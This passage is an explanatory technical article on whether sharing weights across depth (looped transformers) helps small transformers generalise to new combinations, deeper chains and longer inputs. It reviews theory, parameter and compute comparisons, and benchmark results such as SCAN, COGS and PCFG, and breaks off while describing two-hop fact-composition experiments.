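# Does sharing weights across depth help small transformers generalise to unfamiliar structure?

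## What does it mean to reuse weights across depth, and what counts as unfamiliar structure?

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of tokens (words, digits or other symbols) through a series of layers. In the standard design, each layer has its own weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so a deeper network has more weights. Sharing weights across depth allows a network to be deeper without adding weights. The network runs one layer, or a short block of layers, several times, and each pass takes the previous pass's output as its input. Researchers call such a model looped, recurrent-depth, universal or weight-shared. A standard transformer is called untied.

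Sharing weights across depth could help generalisation because many problems consist of one operation applied repeatedly, such as following a link, carrying a digit or evaluating the innermost bracket. A network that repeats one block might learn the operation once and then solve problems structured differently from any in its training data. It might instead do worse because it has fewer parameters. Experiments on small transformers try to test which happens, but interpreting them requires checking how the test problems differ from the training problems and what the compared networks have in common.

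### Inside a layer

Each token enters the network as a vector of d numbers, where d is the network's width. The vectors for all positions make up the hidden state, which each layer updates in two steps.

Attention comes first and moves information between positions. Three weight matrices turn each position's vector into a query, a key and a value. The match between one position's query and another's key determines how much of the second position's value flows to the first:

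Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

Here d is the length of each query, and softmax turns the match scores into positive shares that sum to one. Layers usually run several of these "heads" in parallel, and a fourth matrix merges their outputs. A feed-forward network then works on each position separately. It expands the vector, usually to four times its length, applies a simple nonlinear function and shrinks the result back. Attention and the feed-forward network both add their output to the hidden state instead of overwriting it, so earlier results stay available to later layers unless something cancels them.

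Write g_l for layer number l, and h(l) for the hidden state after it. An untied model with N layers computes

h(l) = g_l(h(l−1)), for l = 1, 2, …, N

with N different functions. A weight-shared model computes

h(t) = f(h(t−1)), for t = 1, 2, …, T

with the same f every time. The block f can itself contain several layers. One application of it is a loop, and the effective depth is the number of layer applications in one forward pass: layers in the block times loops. Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Loop*, write 4 × 8 for a four-layer block that runs eight times. Its effective depth is 32, the same as that of an untied stack of 32 layers.

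Few working models are this simple. Sesodia's team add a small learned vector to the state before each loop to mark which loop it is. Other models feed the original input back into the block every time, which is called input injection. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) write it as h(t+1) = F(h(t), e), where e is the embedded input, in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* The sharing can also be partial. *Looped Transformers*, a review of the field by Le, Doan and colleagues (2026), distinguishes strict sharing, where every loop uses identical weights, from relaxed sharing, where each loop also gets a few weights of its own.

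Models also differ in how much of the network they loop. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) compares two language models, Ouro and Huginn. Ouro runs its whole stack of 48 layers four times. Huginn loops only a four-layer core, with two ordinary layers before it and two after, and the user can choose the number of loops. At 16 loops, Huginn's effective depth is 2 + 4 × 16 + 2 = 68 layers, though it stores only eight distinct layers.

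### The Universal Transformer and ALBERT

The idea goes back to Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Transformers*. They argued that a fixed stack of distinct layers gives up something older recurrent networks had, a bias towards learning iterative procedures, and they put it back by making the transformer recurrent over depth. With X = H(t−1) + P(t), one loop of their model is

A(t) = LayerNorm(X + SelfAttention(X))

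H(t) = LayerNorm(A(t) + Transition(A(t)))

H holds the vectors for all positions, LayerNorm rescales each vector, and Transition is the feed-forward step (or, on some tasks, a convolution). P(t) is a fixed signal that encodes the position in the sequence and the loop number. When the model runs for a set number of loops, it is exactly a transformer whose layers all share the same weights.

The second ingredient was halting. Some symbols are harder to interpret than others, so Dehghani and colleagues let each position stop at its own time. After every loop, a small learned function turns the position's state into a probability of stopping. Once the sum of these probabilities crosses a threshold, the position halts and its state is copied forward while other positions continue. The computation ends when all positions have halted or the model reaches a maximum number of loops. On short stories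 followed by a question, positions took 2.3 loops on average when the answer depended on one fact in the story, and 3.8 when it depended on three. A model can also share weights without this halting mechanism by running a fixed number of loops, as in many of the later experiments. The Universal Transformer also beat the standard one on several tests with inputs longer than any in training, and much of the interest in unfamiliar structure began with those results.

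A year later, a group at Google shared weights to save memory. In *ALBERT*, Lan, Chen and colleagues (2019) modified BERT, Google's text-reading transformer, so that all its layers used the same weights. Soricut and Lan (2019) explained in the announcement post, also titled *ALBERT*, that BERT-style networks often learned similar operations at different layers, so storing them separately looked redundant. The base model shrank from 108 million weights to 12 million.

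Part of that saving came from a smaller table of word vectors. When both versions used the small table, sharing weights cut the parameter count from 89 million to 12 million and lowered the average score on five language benchmarks from 81.6 to 80.1. Sharing only the attention weights did not lower the score (81.7), and nearly all of the drop came from sharing the feed-forward weights.

ALBERT also shows that the number of weights a model stores is a poor guide to how much computation it does. ALBERT-large had 18 million weights, compared with BERT-large's 334 million, but processed its training data only 1.7 times as fast. The largest version of ALBERT, which was four times as wide as BERT-large, still stored fewer weights (235 million) but ran at about a third of BERT-large's speed.

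### Two ways to separate storage from computation

*Benchmarking down-scaled (not so large) pre-trained language models* (2021) counts 12d² weights in a layer of width d, leaving out minor terms and the table of token vectors. The matrices that produce queries, keys and values hold 3d² weights, the matrix that merges the heads holds d², and the two feed-forward matrices, one from d to 4d and one back, hold 8d².

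At d = 256 that comes to about 786,000 weights per layer. A four-layer block therefore stores about 3.1 million weights, whether it runs once or eight times. An untied stack of 32 layers stores about 25.2 million. The models in *Inside the Loop* have these shapes and close to the estimated number of weights, at 3.22 million and 25.72 million.

Sharing weights allows a model to be deeper without storing more weights, but it doesn't reduce the arithmetic. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates that a forward pass takes roughly two arithmetic operations per weight for each token, plus a term for comparing positions that stays small unless the input is long relative to the width. This estimate assumes that each weight is used once. The looped model uses each weight eight times, so both networks perform about 50 million operations per token.

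A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer works from the other side. It replaces the single feed-forward network with several alternatives, the experts, and adds a small learned router that picks a few of them for each token. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) gives the output for a token with hidden vector h as

y = Σ g_i(h) E_i(h)

where the sum runs over the k experts with the highest router scores, E_i is expert i and g_i(h) is the weight the router gives it. Attention has no such choice to make. As *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) points out, it stays active for every token, as does the "shared expert" that some designs add. (That expert is shared between tokens, which has nothing to do with sharing across depth.)

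In a layer of width d = 256 with eight experts, one of them active for each token, attention has 4d² weights, about 0.26 million, and each expert has 8d², about 0.52 million. The layer stores roughly 4.5 million weights, all of which have to be in memory, but each token uses only 0.8 million of them, the same number as in an ordinary layer. Experts therefore let a model store more weights without increasing the computation per token, whereas sharing lets it add depth without storing more weights.

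A model can both share weights across depth and use experts. A four-layer block with eight experts per layer stores about 17.8 million weights. Looped eight times, it does no more arithmetic than the 32-layer stack, apart from the small amount the router adds. The experts add back some of the weights that sharing removed, and they do so in the feed-forward part, where sharing reduced ALBERT's accuracy.

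### Kinds of unfamiliar structure

An ordinary test uses new examples of a familiar kind. In *Inside the Loop*, the model receives a random cycle of 16 nodes and must output the node a given number of hops from a starting point. There are about 1.3 trillion such cycles, so a test cycle is almost certainly new. But training covers every hop count in the test, from 1 to 15, so the structure of the problem is familiar. In an out-of-distribution (OOD) test, the problems differ from everything in training in some specified way. Four such differences matter for small transformers.

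The first kind of unfamiliar structure is a new combination of known pieces. *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) uses the philosopher Jerry Fodor's classic example that anyone who understands "John loves Mary" by its rules also understands "Mary loves John". Handling such combinations is called systematic generalisation. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) applies the term to combining stored facts that were never combined with any others during training. Suppose a model learns that Ada's teacher is Ben and that Ben's sister is Cleo, but practises two-step questions only about other people. The test asks for the sister of Ada's teacher. Systematic generalisation is hard for ordinary networks. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) tested three architectures on an artificial language task. The transformer's score on new combinations was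 22% below its overall accuracy, and the other two architectures' scores were a third below theirs.

Greater depth means more successive steps than any training problem needed, each step depending on the one before. If the links in a cycle run 3 → 11 → 6 → 2 → 9, a model trained on up to three hops can get from 3 to 2, but it has to extrapolate to reach 9, which takes a fourth hop. Nesting brackets more deeply than in training requires the same kind of extrapolation.

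Greater length means a longer input, which need not require a longer chain of reasoning. In *Universal Transformers*, Dehghani and colleagues trained models to copy strings of 40 digits and tested them on strings of 400. A more deeply nested expression is usually longer too, so length and depth are easy to confuse. One family of tasks in the paper, on predicting the output of short computer programs, varies the two separately: "length" is the number of digits in the integers, and "nesting" is how many times operations combine. The sum 48213 + 70952 is longer than 4 + 7 but no more nested, whereas ((4 + 7) − 2) × 3 is more nested but uses only single digits. Long inputs may also be hard simply because they are long. *Compositionality decomposed* checks for this by comparing its models with others whose training included some longer sequences.

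New rules are the most demanding case. For example, a model might practise on grid puzzles in which shapes change colour or slide to an edge, then see two solved examples in which every shape is mirrored and have to complete a third. Mirroring is a new operation, and rearranging or repeating the practised operations may not produce it.

In weight-shared models, the number of loops can also change at test time. Solving a longer chain than any in training is different from staying accurate over more loops than any in training. For example, a model trained with eight loops on three-hop questions might answer a five-hop question within its usual eight loops. Le and colleagues therefore ask experimenters to report four numbers: the reasoning steps and loops used in training, and those used in testing.

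### What a comparison can hold equal

A matched comparison tests whether sharing helps by training a weight-shared model and an untied model that are equal in some respect. The table compares the 4 × 8 model of width 256 with three reasonable alternatives.

| Model | Width | Stored weights | Weight uses per token | Effective depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-shared, 4 layers × 8 loops | 256 | 3.1M | 25.2M | 32 |
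| Untied, same width and depth | 256 | 25.2M | 25.2M | 32 |
| Untied, same width and parameters | 256 | 3.1M | 3.1M | 4 |
| Untied, same depth and parameters | about 90 | 3.1M | 3.1M | 32 |

None of the three comparisons is fair. The first model needs eight times as much storage as the looped model, and the second has an eighth of the depth. The third is so narrow that it has about a third as many numbers at each position, and it does an eighth of the arithmetic. A fully looped model uses every weight T times per token and an untied model uses each weight once, so the ratio of computation to parameters is T for the looped model and 1 for the untied one, whatever their widths and depths. If T is above 1, a looped and an untied model with the same number of parameters therefore can't do the same amount of computation.

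*When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) compares looped models of width 192 and 4.89 million weights with untied models of equal effective depth, 44 or 88 layers. At the same width, the untied models have 19.6 and 39.1 million weights. Reducing them to about 4.9 million means cutting the width to 96 for the 44-layer model and 66 for the 88-layer model. If a narrower model then does badly, the cause could as easily be its width as its lack of sharing.

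The choice of comparison can change which model does better. *Truncate or Not?* (2026), a study of language models, compares a two-loop model with an untied model that has a separate copy of the block for each loop. At equal width, the untied model has about 1.5 times the weights and uses the same computation per token. The looped model then predicts text slightly worse, by 0.013 nats on average (a nat is a unit of prediction error). When the looped model is widened until it has about 80% of the untied model's weights, it predicts better in all twelve pairs of runs, but it also uses 15 to 22% more computation.

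Experts partly solve this problem, because they add weights without adding computation. With eleven or twelve experts per layer and one active, the four-layer looped block would have about as many weights as the 32-layer stack and use about as much computation, at the same width and effective depth. *Depth-Recurrent Attention Mixture (Dreamer)* (2026) makes similar comparisons. Its looped models and their untied rivals both contain experts, and at equal depth it matches computation by adjusting the size of the experts and matches parameters by adjusting their number. The drawback is that the two networks then differ in the number and size of their experts, as well as in whether they share weights.

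## Why would one repeated block generalise differently from a stack of distinct layers?

An untied model can represent everything that a weight-shared model of the same width and effective depth can, and a great deal more. For example, if every later group of four layers in an untied 32-layer stack has the same weights as the first four, the stack computes exactly what a four-layer block computes in eight loops. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) likewise describe a looped transformer run to a fixed depth as a special case of a standard transformer of that depth. The same holds with extras such as input injection, as long as the untied model has them too.

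At fixed depth, then, sharing weights only reduces the set of functions a model can represent. If a looped model still generalises better than its untied counterpart, training may have found a better solution that the untied model could also represent but didn't learn. Alternatively, someone may have run the loop for longer than in training, which a finished stack of 32 layers doesn't allow. If the two models instead have the same number of weights and the same width, the looped one is much deeper, and depth adds to what a network can compute.

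### Following four pointers by hand

Suppose a prompt lists the links 3 → 11, 11 → 6, 6 → 2 and 2 → 9 in shuffled order, and the task is to find the node four hops from node 3. Each node has its own vector, with a 1 in one place and 0 elsewhere, and e₃ is the vector for node 3. The position that holds the link 3 → 11 has e₃ as its key and e₁₁ as its value, and the other links follow the same pattern. The answer position starts with e₃.

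In each loop, the answer position uses its current vector as a query. The query e₃ scores 1 against the key of the link 3 → 11 and 0 against the rest. If the block multiplies these scores by a large number before the softmax, nearly all the attention goes to that one link, which returns e₁₁. Attention adds its output to the hidden state, so the feed-forward network then has to delete e₃. That leaves e₁₁, and the next loop can start from there with the same weights:

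| Loop | Query | Matching link | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e₃ | 3 → 11 | e₁₁ |
| 2 | e₁₁ | 11 → 6 | e₆ |
| 3 | e₆ | 6 → 2 | e₂ |
| 4 | e₂ | 2 → 9 | e₉ |

The repeated block handles a fifth hop by running a fifth time. A real model also has to stop at the right hop, for example by storing the number of hops left and counting down. An untied stack can run the same procedure, but for four hops it needs four layers that each contain the lookup and the deletion, and training has to produce all four. If no training question goes beyond three hops, no example trains a fourth layer to do a lookup.

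In a faster procedure, every link's position does a lookup simultaneously, replacing its target with its target's target. After one loop, the position for node 3 holds 6, which is two hops on, and the position for node 6 holds 9. In the next loop, the position for node 3 looks up node 6 and gets 9, which is four hops on. In general, t loops cover 2^t hops. Much of the theory below relies on this doubling trick, but it is more awkward to extend, because a third loop gives the eighth hop, and reaching the fifth means combining a jump of four with a jump of one.

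### What sharing could improve

One argument for sharing weights is that it lets a model use memorised facts at later steps of a multi-step question. To name the sister of Ada's teacher, a model first has to retrieve the teacher, Ben, and then retrieve a fact about Ben. An untied stack may have stored that second fact only in its early layers, where one-step questions needed it, and those layers have already run by the time the model has retrieved "Ben". *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) describes a looped model as able to apply the same retrieval machinery again after each new intermediate entity. If this argument is right, looped models should do better on new combinations of memorised facts, even without extra loops. The advantage should be much smaller when the facts are in the prompt, as in the pointer example, because every layer can read the prompt through attention. The next section covers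 the evidence on where trained models store their facts.

Weight sharing may also affect generalisation through training. Every loop contributes to the gradient of the same weights, and each update changes all the loops at once, as Le and colleagues note in their review. The loops' gradients partly cancel when a change would help with the first hop but harm the third, and add up when it would help with every hop. Training should therefore favour one operation that works anywhere in the chain. If so, looped models should do better when the steps are alike, even at the number of loops they trained with. They might also learn such tasks more reliably. On the pointer task, Sesodia and colleagues' looped model succeeded in all five runs at a learning rate where their untied model never did, although the untied model succeeded in four of five runs at a lower rate.

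Sharing weights doesn't guarantee that every loop does the same thing. In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) trained a two-layer block to take eight hops in eight loops, with feedback only on the final answer. When they read off the model's prediction after each loop, they found that some walks advanced by about one node per loop and others by about two, all in the same trained model. The weights stay the same, but the hidden state entering them changes and can select a different operation. To confirm this, they froze a similar block trained for six loops and learned a linear adjustment to the hidden state before one additional loop. One adjustment made the block advance by one node with 99.6% accuracy, and another made it advance by two with 98.2%.

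The remaining argument is that a looped model can run more loops at test time, which might let it solve longer chains than any in training. An untied model can't add depth this way. This argument predicts an advantage only when the model runs more loops than it did in training, so it needs a separate test from the argument about training. Many studies don't include one. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) points to work that reported strong reasoning results for looped models but tested them only on familiar kinds of problem and at the training depth. Such results can't show whether the models would extrapolate with more loops.

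### Where sharing should do worse

By the same reasoning, sharing should do worse on other tasks. If a problem needs one operation first, a different one next and a third at the end, a single block has to hold all three and switch between them. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single block can do this, but the one constructed in the proof is large. The proof converts any transformer with L layers, of which R are distinct, into one layer that reproduces it in L loops. This layer contains all R distinct layers side by side and uses a loop counter to switch on the right one. It needs R times as many attention heads, a feed-forward network slightly more than R times as wide, and R + 2 extra numbers in each hidden vector. When all the original layers differ, the looped layer is about as large as the whole stack and has to run in full at every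 loop, so sharing saves no storage and multiplies the arithmetic.

Xu and Sato (2024), in *On Expressive Power of Looped Transformers*, looked at how well a single looped layer of fixed size can approximate an arbitrary continuous function of a sequence. The error shrinks as the number of loops r grows, but slowly. For N tokens of dimension d, it depends on a grid spacing

δ = ((r − N)/2)^(−1/((N+1)d+1))

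With ten tokens of dimension one, halving δ takes about 4,000 times as many loops. The error bound also depends on how sharply an output changes when its own token or its context changes, which Xu and Sato regard as a limitation specific to looped models. To address this, they gave each loop its own scaling factors so that the loops could differ a little, and this improved results in their experiments. The bound describes one construction, so it doesn't prove that every looped model has this weakness.

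A looped model should also do worse on tasks that depend on a large store of facts, because it has fewer weights to store them in. Saunshi's team saw this pattern in language models, where looping hurt factual recall more than reasoning.

### What depth makes possible

When a looped and an untied model have the same number of weights, the looped model's main advantage is its greater depth. The theory of how depth affects what a model can compute comes from work on circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits can solve with constant depth and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with input length. The gates can take the AND, the OR or the majority vote of any number of inputs. These circuits can count easily, but researchers believe that many long chains of dependent steps are beyond them.

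A transformer of fixed depth can solve only problems in TC^0. Merrill and Sabharwal, in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025), proved that it can solve all of them if the input includes enough padding tokens to serve as working space. They also proved that padded transformers that loop a number of times proportional to (log n)^d, where n is the input length, solve exactly the problems in TC^d, whose circuits may grow in depth at that same rate. These results assume numerical precision that grows with the input. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) shows that with constant precision, these transformers instead solve exactly the problems in AC^d, whose circuits have no majority gates.

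*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, by the same two researchers, shows what a logarithmic number of loops can do on two problems. One is recognising a regular language, a set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can check symbol by symbol. Reading a string of n symbols in order takes n steps. But each symbol acts as a rule for moving from one state to another, and two neighbouring rules can be combined into one. Combining them in pairs turns n rules into n/2, then n/4, and leaves a single rule after about log₂ n rounds. The construction repeats an eight-layer block once per round, then applies nine ordinary layers, with the same weights for every input length.

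The other problem is graph connectivity: does any path lead from one vertex to another? If B_l(i, j) means that a path of at most 2^l steps leads from i to j, then

B_(l+1)(i, j) holds if, for some vertex k, B_l(i, k) and B_l(k, j) both hold.

This uses the doubling trick again, with a search over every possible midpoint. A two-layer block does one round, and about log₂ n rounds are enough to answer the question for a graph of n vertices. But the search needs n³ padding tokens, so a graph of 100 vertices needs a million.

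Both constructions also idealise the transformer by assuming that all of a head's attention goes to the best-matching positions and that precision grows with log n. Under these assumptions the proofs are unconditional, but the claim that fixed-depth transformers can't solve these problems depends on the widely believed, though unproved, conjecture that TC0 is smaller than certain larger classes.

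This result also concerns inputs of unlimited length, which no experiment uses. For regular languages, Merrill and Sabharwal give a construction with distinct layers that needs 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers, while their looped version needs 8⌈log₂ n⌉ + 9. With 32 layers, the first handles strings of up to 64 symbols and the looped one only up to four, because a distinct layer can have its position in the stack built into its weights, while the looped block has to compute it. Better looped constructions may exist. Still, these formulas give no reason to expect a model with distinct layers to fail on the short inputs of a typical small experiment.

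Merrill and Sabharwal also tested whether trained transformers benefit from depth as the theory suggests. They trained transformers to compute the running product of up to 1,024 rearrangements of five objects, a hard regular-language problem. They recorded how far into a sequence the best model of each size stayed at least 95% accurate. By their fitted curves, going from 6 to 24 layers extended this from about 23 items to about 310, while making a 6-layer model eight times wider extended it only from about 9 to 30. None of these models shared weights, so the experiment supports the benefit of depth but doesn't test whether sharing helps.

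One limit on depth has been proved without relying on any conjecture. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, studied transformers in which each token can attend only to earlier ones. They proved that L layers can't compose L functions in sequence unless the model's size grows as a power of the input length, whereas L + 1 layers can do it with a far smaller model. A looped model is a special case of an untied one, so the limit also applies to its effective depth. However, the limit doesn't constrain models of realistic size. For two layers, it rules out only models in which heads × head width × bits of precision is at most n^(1/256), where n is the input length. That is about 1.06 for an input of a million tokens. The functions also take an extra argument at each step, which makes the task harder than following pointers. *Language models can learn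 implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) notes that a comparable bound for plain multi-hop lookup appears to be an open problem.

### Theorems and experiments on multi-hop tasks

Saunshi and colleagues studied looped models on a problem of this kind, called p-hop. The model is given a string of letters. Starting from the last letter, it finds the most recent earlier occurrence of the same letter, moves to the letter just after it, and repeats this p times. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) had shown that ⌊log₂ p⌋ + 2 layers are enough. Saunshi and colleagues proved that one layer looped that many times is also enough, with a width that doesn't grow with the input. The proof that the number of layers must grow with log p assumes a conjecture about parallel computation.

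They also proved that one layer can combine n elements of any finite group (such as the rearrangements above) in ⌈log₂ n⌉ loops. For a group of 60 elements, the feed-forward network has 3,636 hidden units, roughly one for each entry in the group's 60 × 60 multiplication table. Here the width does grow slowly with n, so a longer sequence may need a different, slightly wider model. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that one trained model will handle sequences longer than those it was trained on.

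Another of their theorems connects loops to chain of thought, where a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. For a fixed input length, a looped model given m blank tokens after the question can reproduce m such steps in m loops. A counter freezes the completed positions, attention passes the newest output along by one position, and the feed-forward network turns it into the next input. Le and colleagues point out that the construction also needs those m extra positions, a wider hidden state and more attention heads, so looping alone doesn't explain the result. They suggest varying the number of loops and the number of blank tokens separately to see which matters.

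Saunshi's team then trained small models to add as many as 32 three-digit numbers, answer p-hop questions on strings of 256 letters, and solve symbolic versions of school word problems with arithmetic modulo 7. The table gives their accuracy in per cent.

| Task | Untied, full depth | One layer, looped to the same depth | One layer, run once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 32 numbers (depth 12) | 100.0 | 99.6 | 0.0 |
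| 32 hops (depth 6) | 99.6 | 99.5 | 49.0 |
| Word problems (depth 8) | 73.2 | 73.2 | 24.5 |

The looped layer has a twelfth, a sixth or an eighth as many weights as the untied stack. Depth evidently matters far more than the number of weights on these tasks. On the 32-hop questions, the trained model succeeded with six loops, one fewer than the theorem's construction uses. For addition, the team reported the best of three runs because they wanted to know what the models could express.

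The results provide little evidence about unfamiliar structure, because the test problems were mostly new examples of familiar kinds. One exception was adding 24 numbers, since training used only 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32. But 24 lies inside that range, and the untied model scored 100% on it, so a looped model could not do better. The table does show that removing most of the distinct weights barely reduces performance on these tasks.

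### A solution that exists is not always the one that training finds

An expressivity theorem shows that suitable weights exist, and training may end up somewhere else. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, worked out a case where the difference is visible in a formula. Their model is a stripped-down looped transformer, with no softmax and no feed-forward network, that has to decide which vertices of a graph are connected. The input is a matrix P that spreads information from each vertex to its neighbours, and every loop triples the distance covered. For training data that treats all vertices alike and a symmetric starting point, they proved that the whole model reduces to one number, γ. After t loops its state is

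H_t = E + γ^((3^t − 1)/2) (P^(3^t) − E)

where E is a uniform matrix that contains no information about the graph. With γ = 1 the model spreads information perfectly, and more loops only help. Training with K loops gives this instead:

γ = (1 + δ/κ)^(−2/(3^K − 1))

Here δ measures the error that perfect spreading would still leave after K loops on the training graphs, and κ is the average number of separate components beyond the first. If K loops don't fully resolve the training graphs, δ is above zero and γ ends up below 1, meaning that training has weakened the graph signal slightly to reduce the remaining error. This is the best choice at K loops, but the weakening compounds when more loops are run. If the signal keeps 99% of its strength after three loops, it keeps about 75% after six, 43% after seven and 8% after eight, and unconnected vertices start to look connected. In one of the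 team's experiments, a block trained with three loops on paths of four vertices classified paths of 16 vertices perfectly at six loops, but failed with fewer or more.

The mismatch can also affect which algorithm a model learns. Zhang and colleagues found that their looped models worked through sequences in order, although the architecture could implement a faster pairwise procedure. Researchers have proved that training finds the intended algorithm in a few cases. Le and colleagues describe two, in which looped models learn gradient descent or a standard method for finding principal components. Both proofs use simplified attention and specially chosen data distributions.

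In *What Makes Looped Transformers Perform Better Than Non-Recursive Ones*, Gong, Liu and Teng (2025) tried to explain the preference through the shape of the training loss. They picture training as movement down a river valley. They conjecture that standard models produce a valley with a broad, flat floor, which traps the optimiser, and that looped models produce a narrow, steep one, where the optimiser bounces between the walls and keeps moving downstream. In their toy experiment, both models quickly learned the simple sequences, but only the looped one went on improving on the complex ones, from 44.7% to 54.7%. However, the standard model was a single attention layer applied once, while the looped model applied its layer three times, so the extra depth alone could explain the difference. Saunshi and colleagues, who found a similar preference for reasoning in their looped language models,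 describe its cause as an open question.

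## Can a weight-shared model combine known pieces in new ways?

The oldest evidence on this question comes from benchmarks that ask a model to translate short commands or sentences into a formal notation. Training leaves out some combinations of familiar parts, and the test consists of those. Four of these benchmarks recur in work on weight sharing:

| Benchmark | Example input | Correct output | What is unfamiliar in the test |
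|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN | jump twice | JUMP JUMP | Longer outputs, or a command that training showed only by itself |
| CFQ | Was M0 a director and producer of M1 | A database query with both relations | Longer outputs, or sentence structures unlike those in training |
| PCFG | reverse copy O14 O4 C12 J14 W3 | W3 J14 C12 O4 O14 | Longer sequences ("productivity"), or new combinations of operations ("systematicity") |
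| COGS | The puppy slept. | puppy(x1); sleep.agent(x2, x1) | Words in new grammatical roles, or deeper nesting |

Standard transformers did poorly on all four benchmarks at first. They scored 35% on COGS and 50% on the productivity test of PCFG, the artificial language task from *Compositionality decomposed*. Yet they answer new questions of a familiar kind almost perfectly on both benchmarks.

### How much of the improvement came from sharing

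Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) raised those two scores to 85% and 81% in *The Devil is in the Detail*. They changed several things at once, so these gains don't show how much sharing helped. Their models had an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which writes the output. In the shared versions, all encoder layers used one set of weights and all decoder layers used another. These versions had no halting mechanism and no signal for the loop number.

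They also varied how the model represents token order. With absolute positions, each token carries a signal for its place in the sequence, while with relative positions, attention uses the distance between two tokens. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Test | Earlier result | Untied, absolute | Shared, absolute | Untied, relative | Shared, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCFG productivity | 50 | 65 | 78 | unstable | 85 |
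| PCFG systematicity | 72 | 87 | 93 | 89 | 96 |
| COGS | 35 | 80 | 78 | 81 | 77 |
| SCAN, longer outputs | 0 | 30 | 21 | 72 | 100 |
| CFQ, longer outputs | about 66 | 57 | 77 | 64 | 81 |
| CFQ, new structures | 19 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

PCFG gives the clearest support for sharing. On the productivity test, which uses longer sequences, the untied model improved from 50% to 65%, mainly because it trained for about 237 epochs (passes through the training data) instead of 25. Sharing added 13 points and relative positions another 7, so sharing accounts for a bit more than a third of the total improvement. On the systematicity test, which uses new combinations, sharing added 6 points with absolute positions and 7 with relative ones, about a quarter of the total gain of 24 points. The shared and untied models did about the same computation because they had the same width and six layers in each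 half, but the shared model stored only 7.9 million weights, compared with 44.7 million for the untied one.

Longer training helped only when combined with a change in scaling. The standard recipe multiplies the token vectors by a constant before adding the position signal. With that scaling, the untied model averaged 47% on the productivity test even after the longer training, and its scores varied widely between runs. The 65% result came from shrinking the position signal instead.

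On COGS, sharing weights didn't help. Accuracy on familiar sentences quickly levelled off near 100%, and the original experiments stopped training at that point, even though accuracy on unfamiliar sentences was still rising. When Csordás and colleagues turned off early stopping in the original code and changed nothing else, accuracy on unfamiliar sentences rose from 35% to 65%. Changes to the embedding scale, learning rate and training target raised it to about 80% without sharing, and adding sharing lowered it by 2 to 4 points. Sharing may not have helped because the encoder and decoder had only two layers each, so the shared layer ran just twice in each.

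The apparent large advantage of sharing on SCAN depends on the exact length limit for training outputs. The table's figures are for a limit of 26 tokens. With a limit of 27 or more, both models with relative positions scored between 94% and 100%. With a limit of 22, both scored 20%. At that limit, 80% of the test items contain combinations that never appear in training, so sharing seems to have helped with length but not with the missing combinations.

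The shared model's gain on CFQ's longer outputs may not come from weight sharing, because that model was also deeper and wider. It had six layers of width 256 in each half, while the untied model had two layers of width 128. Even with that advantage, the shared model did no better on CFQ's new sentence structures, which test recombination more directly.

### A direct ablation

In *Making Transformers Solve Compositional Tasks*, Ontañón, Ainslie and colleagues (2021) isolated the effect of weight sharing more cleanly. They trained models of six different sizes on twelve tasks, once with untied weights and once with shared weights. Each cell below gives the untied model's accuracy in per cent, followed by the shared model's.

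| Width, layers in each half | PCFG systematicity | COGS | Average over twelve tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, two | 52.7 → 50.1 | 51.1 → 45.0 | 40.3 → 46.8 |
| 64, four | 71.1 → 72.3 | 50.1 → 44.5 | 47.9 → 49.3 |
| 64, six | 74.1 → 78.0 | 47.6 → 45.4 | 37.5 → 43.4 |
| 128, two | 75.8 → 63.8 | 49.8 → 46.5 | 47.1 → 50.8 |
| 128, four | 77.0 → 79.1 | 46.2 → 47.5 | 46.4 → 52.7 |
| 128, six | 75.0 → 82.8 | 45.1 → 45.4 | 39.8 → 42.7 |

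The average rises in all six pairs. Much of the increase comes from simple algorithmic tasks that mostly test longer inputs, such as adding numbers when some are negative, where the largest model went from 67% to 98%. On both the systematicity and productivity tests of PCFG, sharing lowered accuracy when the layer ran twice and raised it when the layer ran four or six times. One would expect this pattern if the benefit comes from reusing an operation.

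The COGS differences are mostly small compared with the variation between runs, although Ontañón and colleagues concluded that sharing seemed to hurt there. CFQ accuracy stayed around 30% with or without sharing. One SCAN test measures whether a model that has seen "jump" only by itself in training can use it wherever "walk" can go. No model reached 2% accuracy on this test, with shared or untied weights.

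Changing the output format improved COGS accuracy far more. When the model labelled each word with its role and its parent in the sentence, instead of writing out the whole formula, a two-layer untied model improved from 28% to 64%. The best labelling model, which shared its weights, reached 78%. In the same year, Akyürek and Andreas reported 83% with a method that learns a lexicon from input words to output symbols. These results suggest that sharing plays a modest role on the language benchmarks. Several later studies of sharing have used artificial facts instead, because researchers can control exactly how each piece appears in training.

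### Facts that training never combined

These studies use memorised facts and two-hop questions like the earlier one about the sister of Ada's teacher. The model must answer in a single forward pass, without writing down the middle entity (here Ben), which researchers call the bridge.

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, generated 40,000 facts about 2,000 entities, with 200 relations and 20 facts per entity. Every fact appeared in training by itself. A random 95% also appeared in two-hop training questions, which require combining two facts. The out-of-distribution (OOD) test used two-hop questions made entirely from the other 5%. The model had therefore been trained on every fact in the test and on combining other facts, but never on combining these ones.

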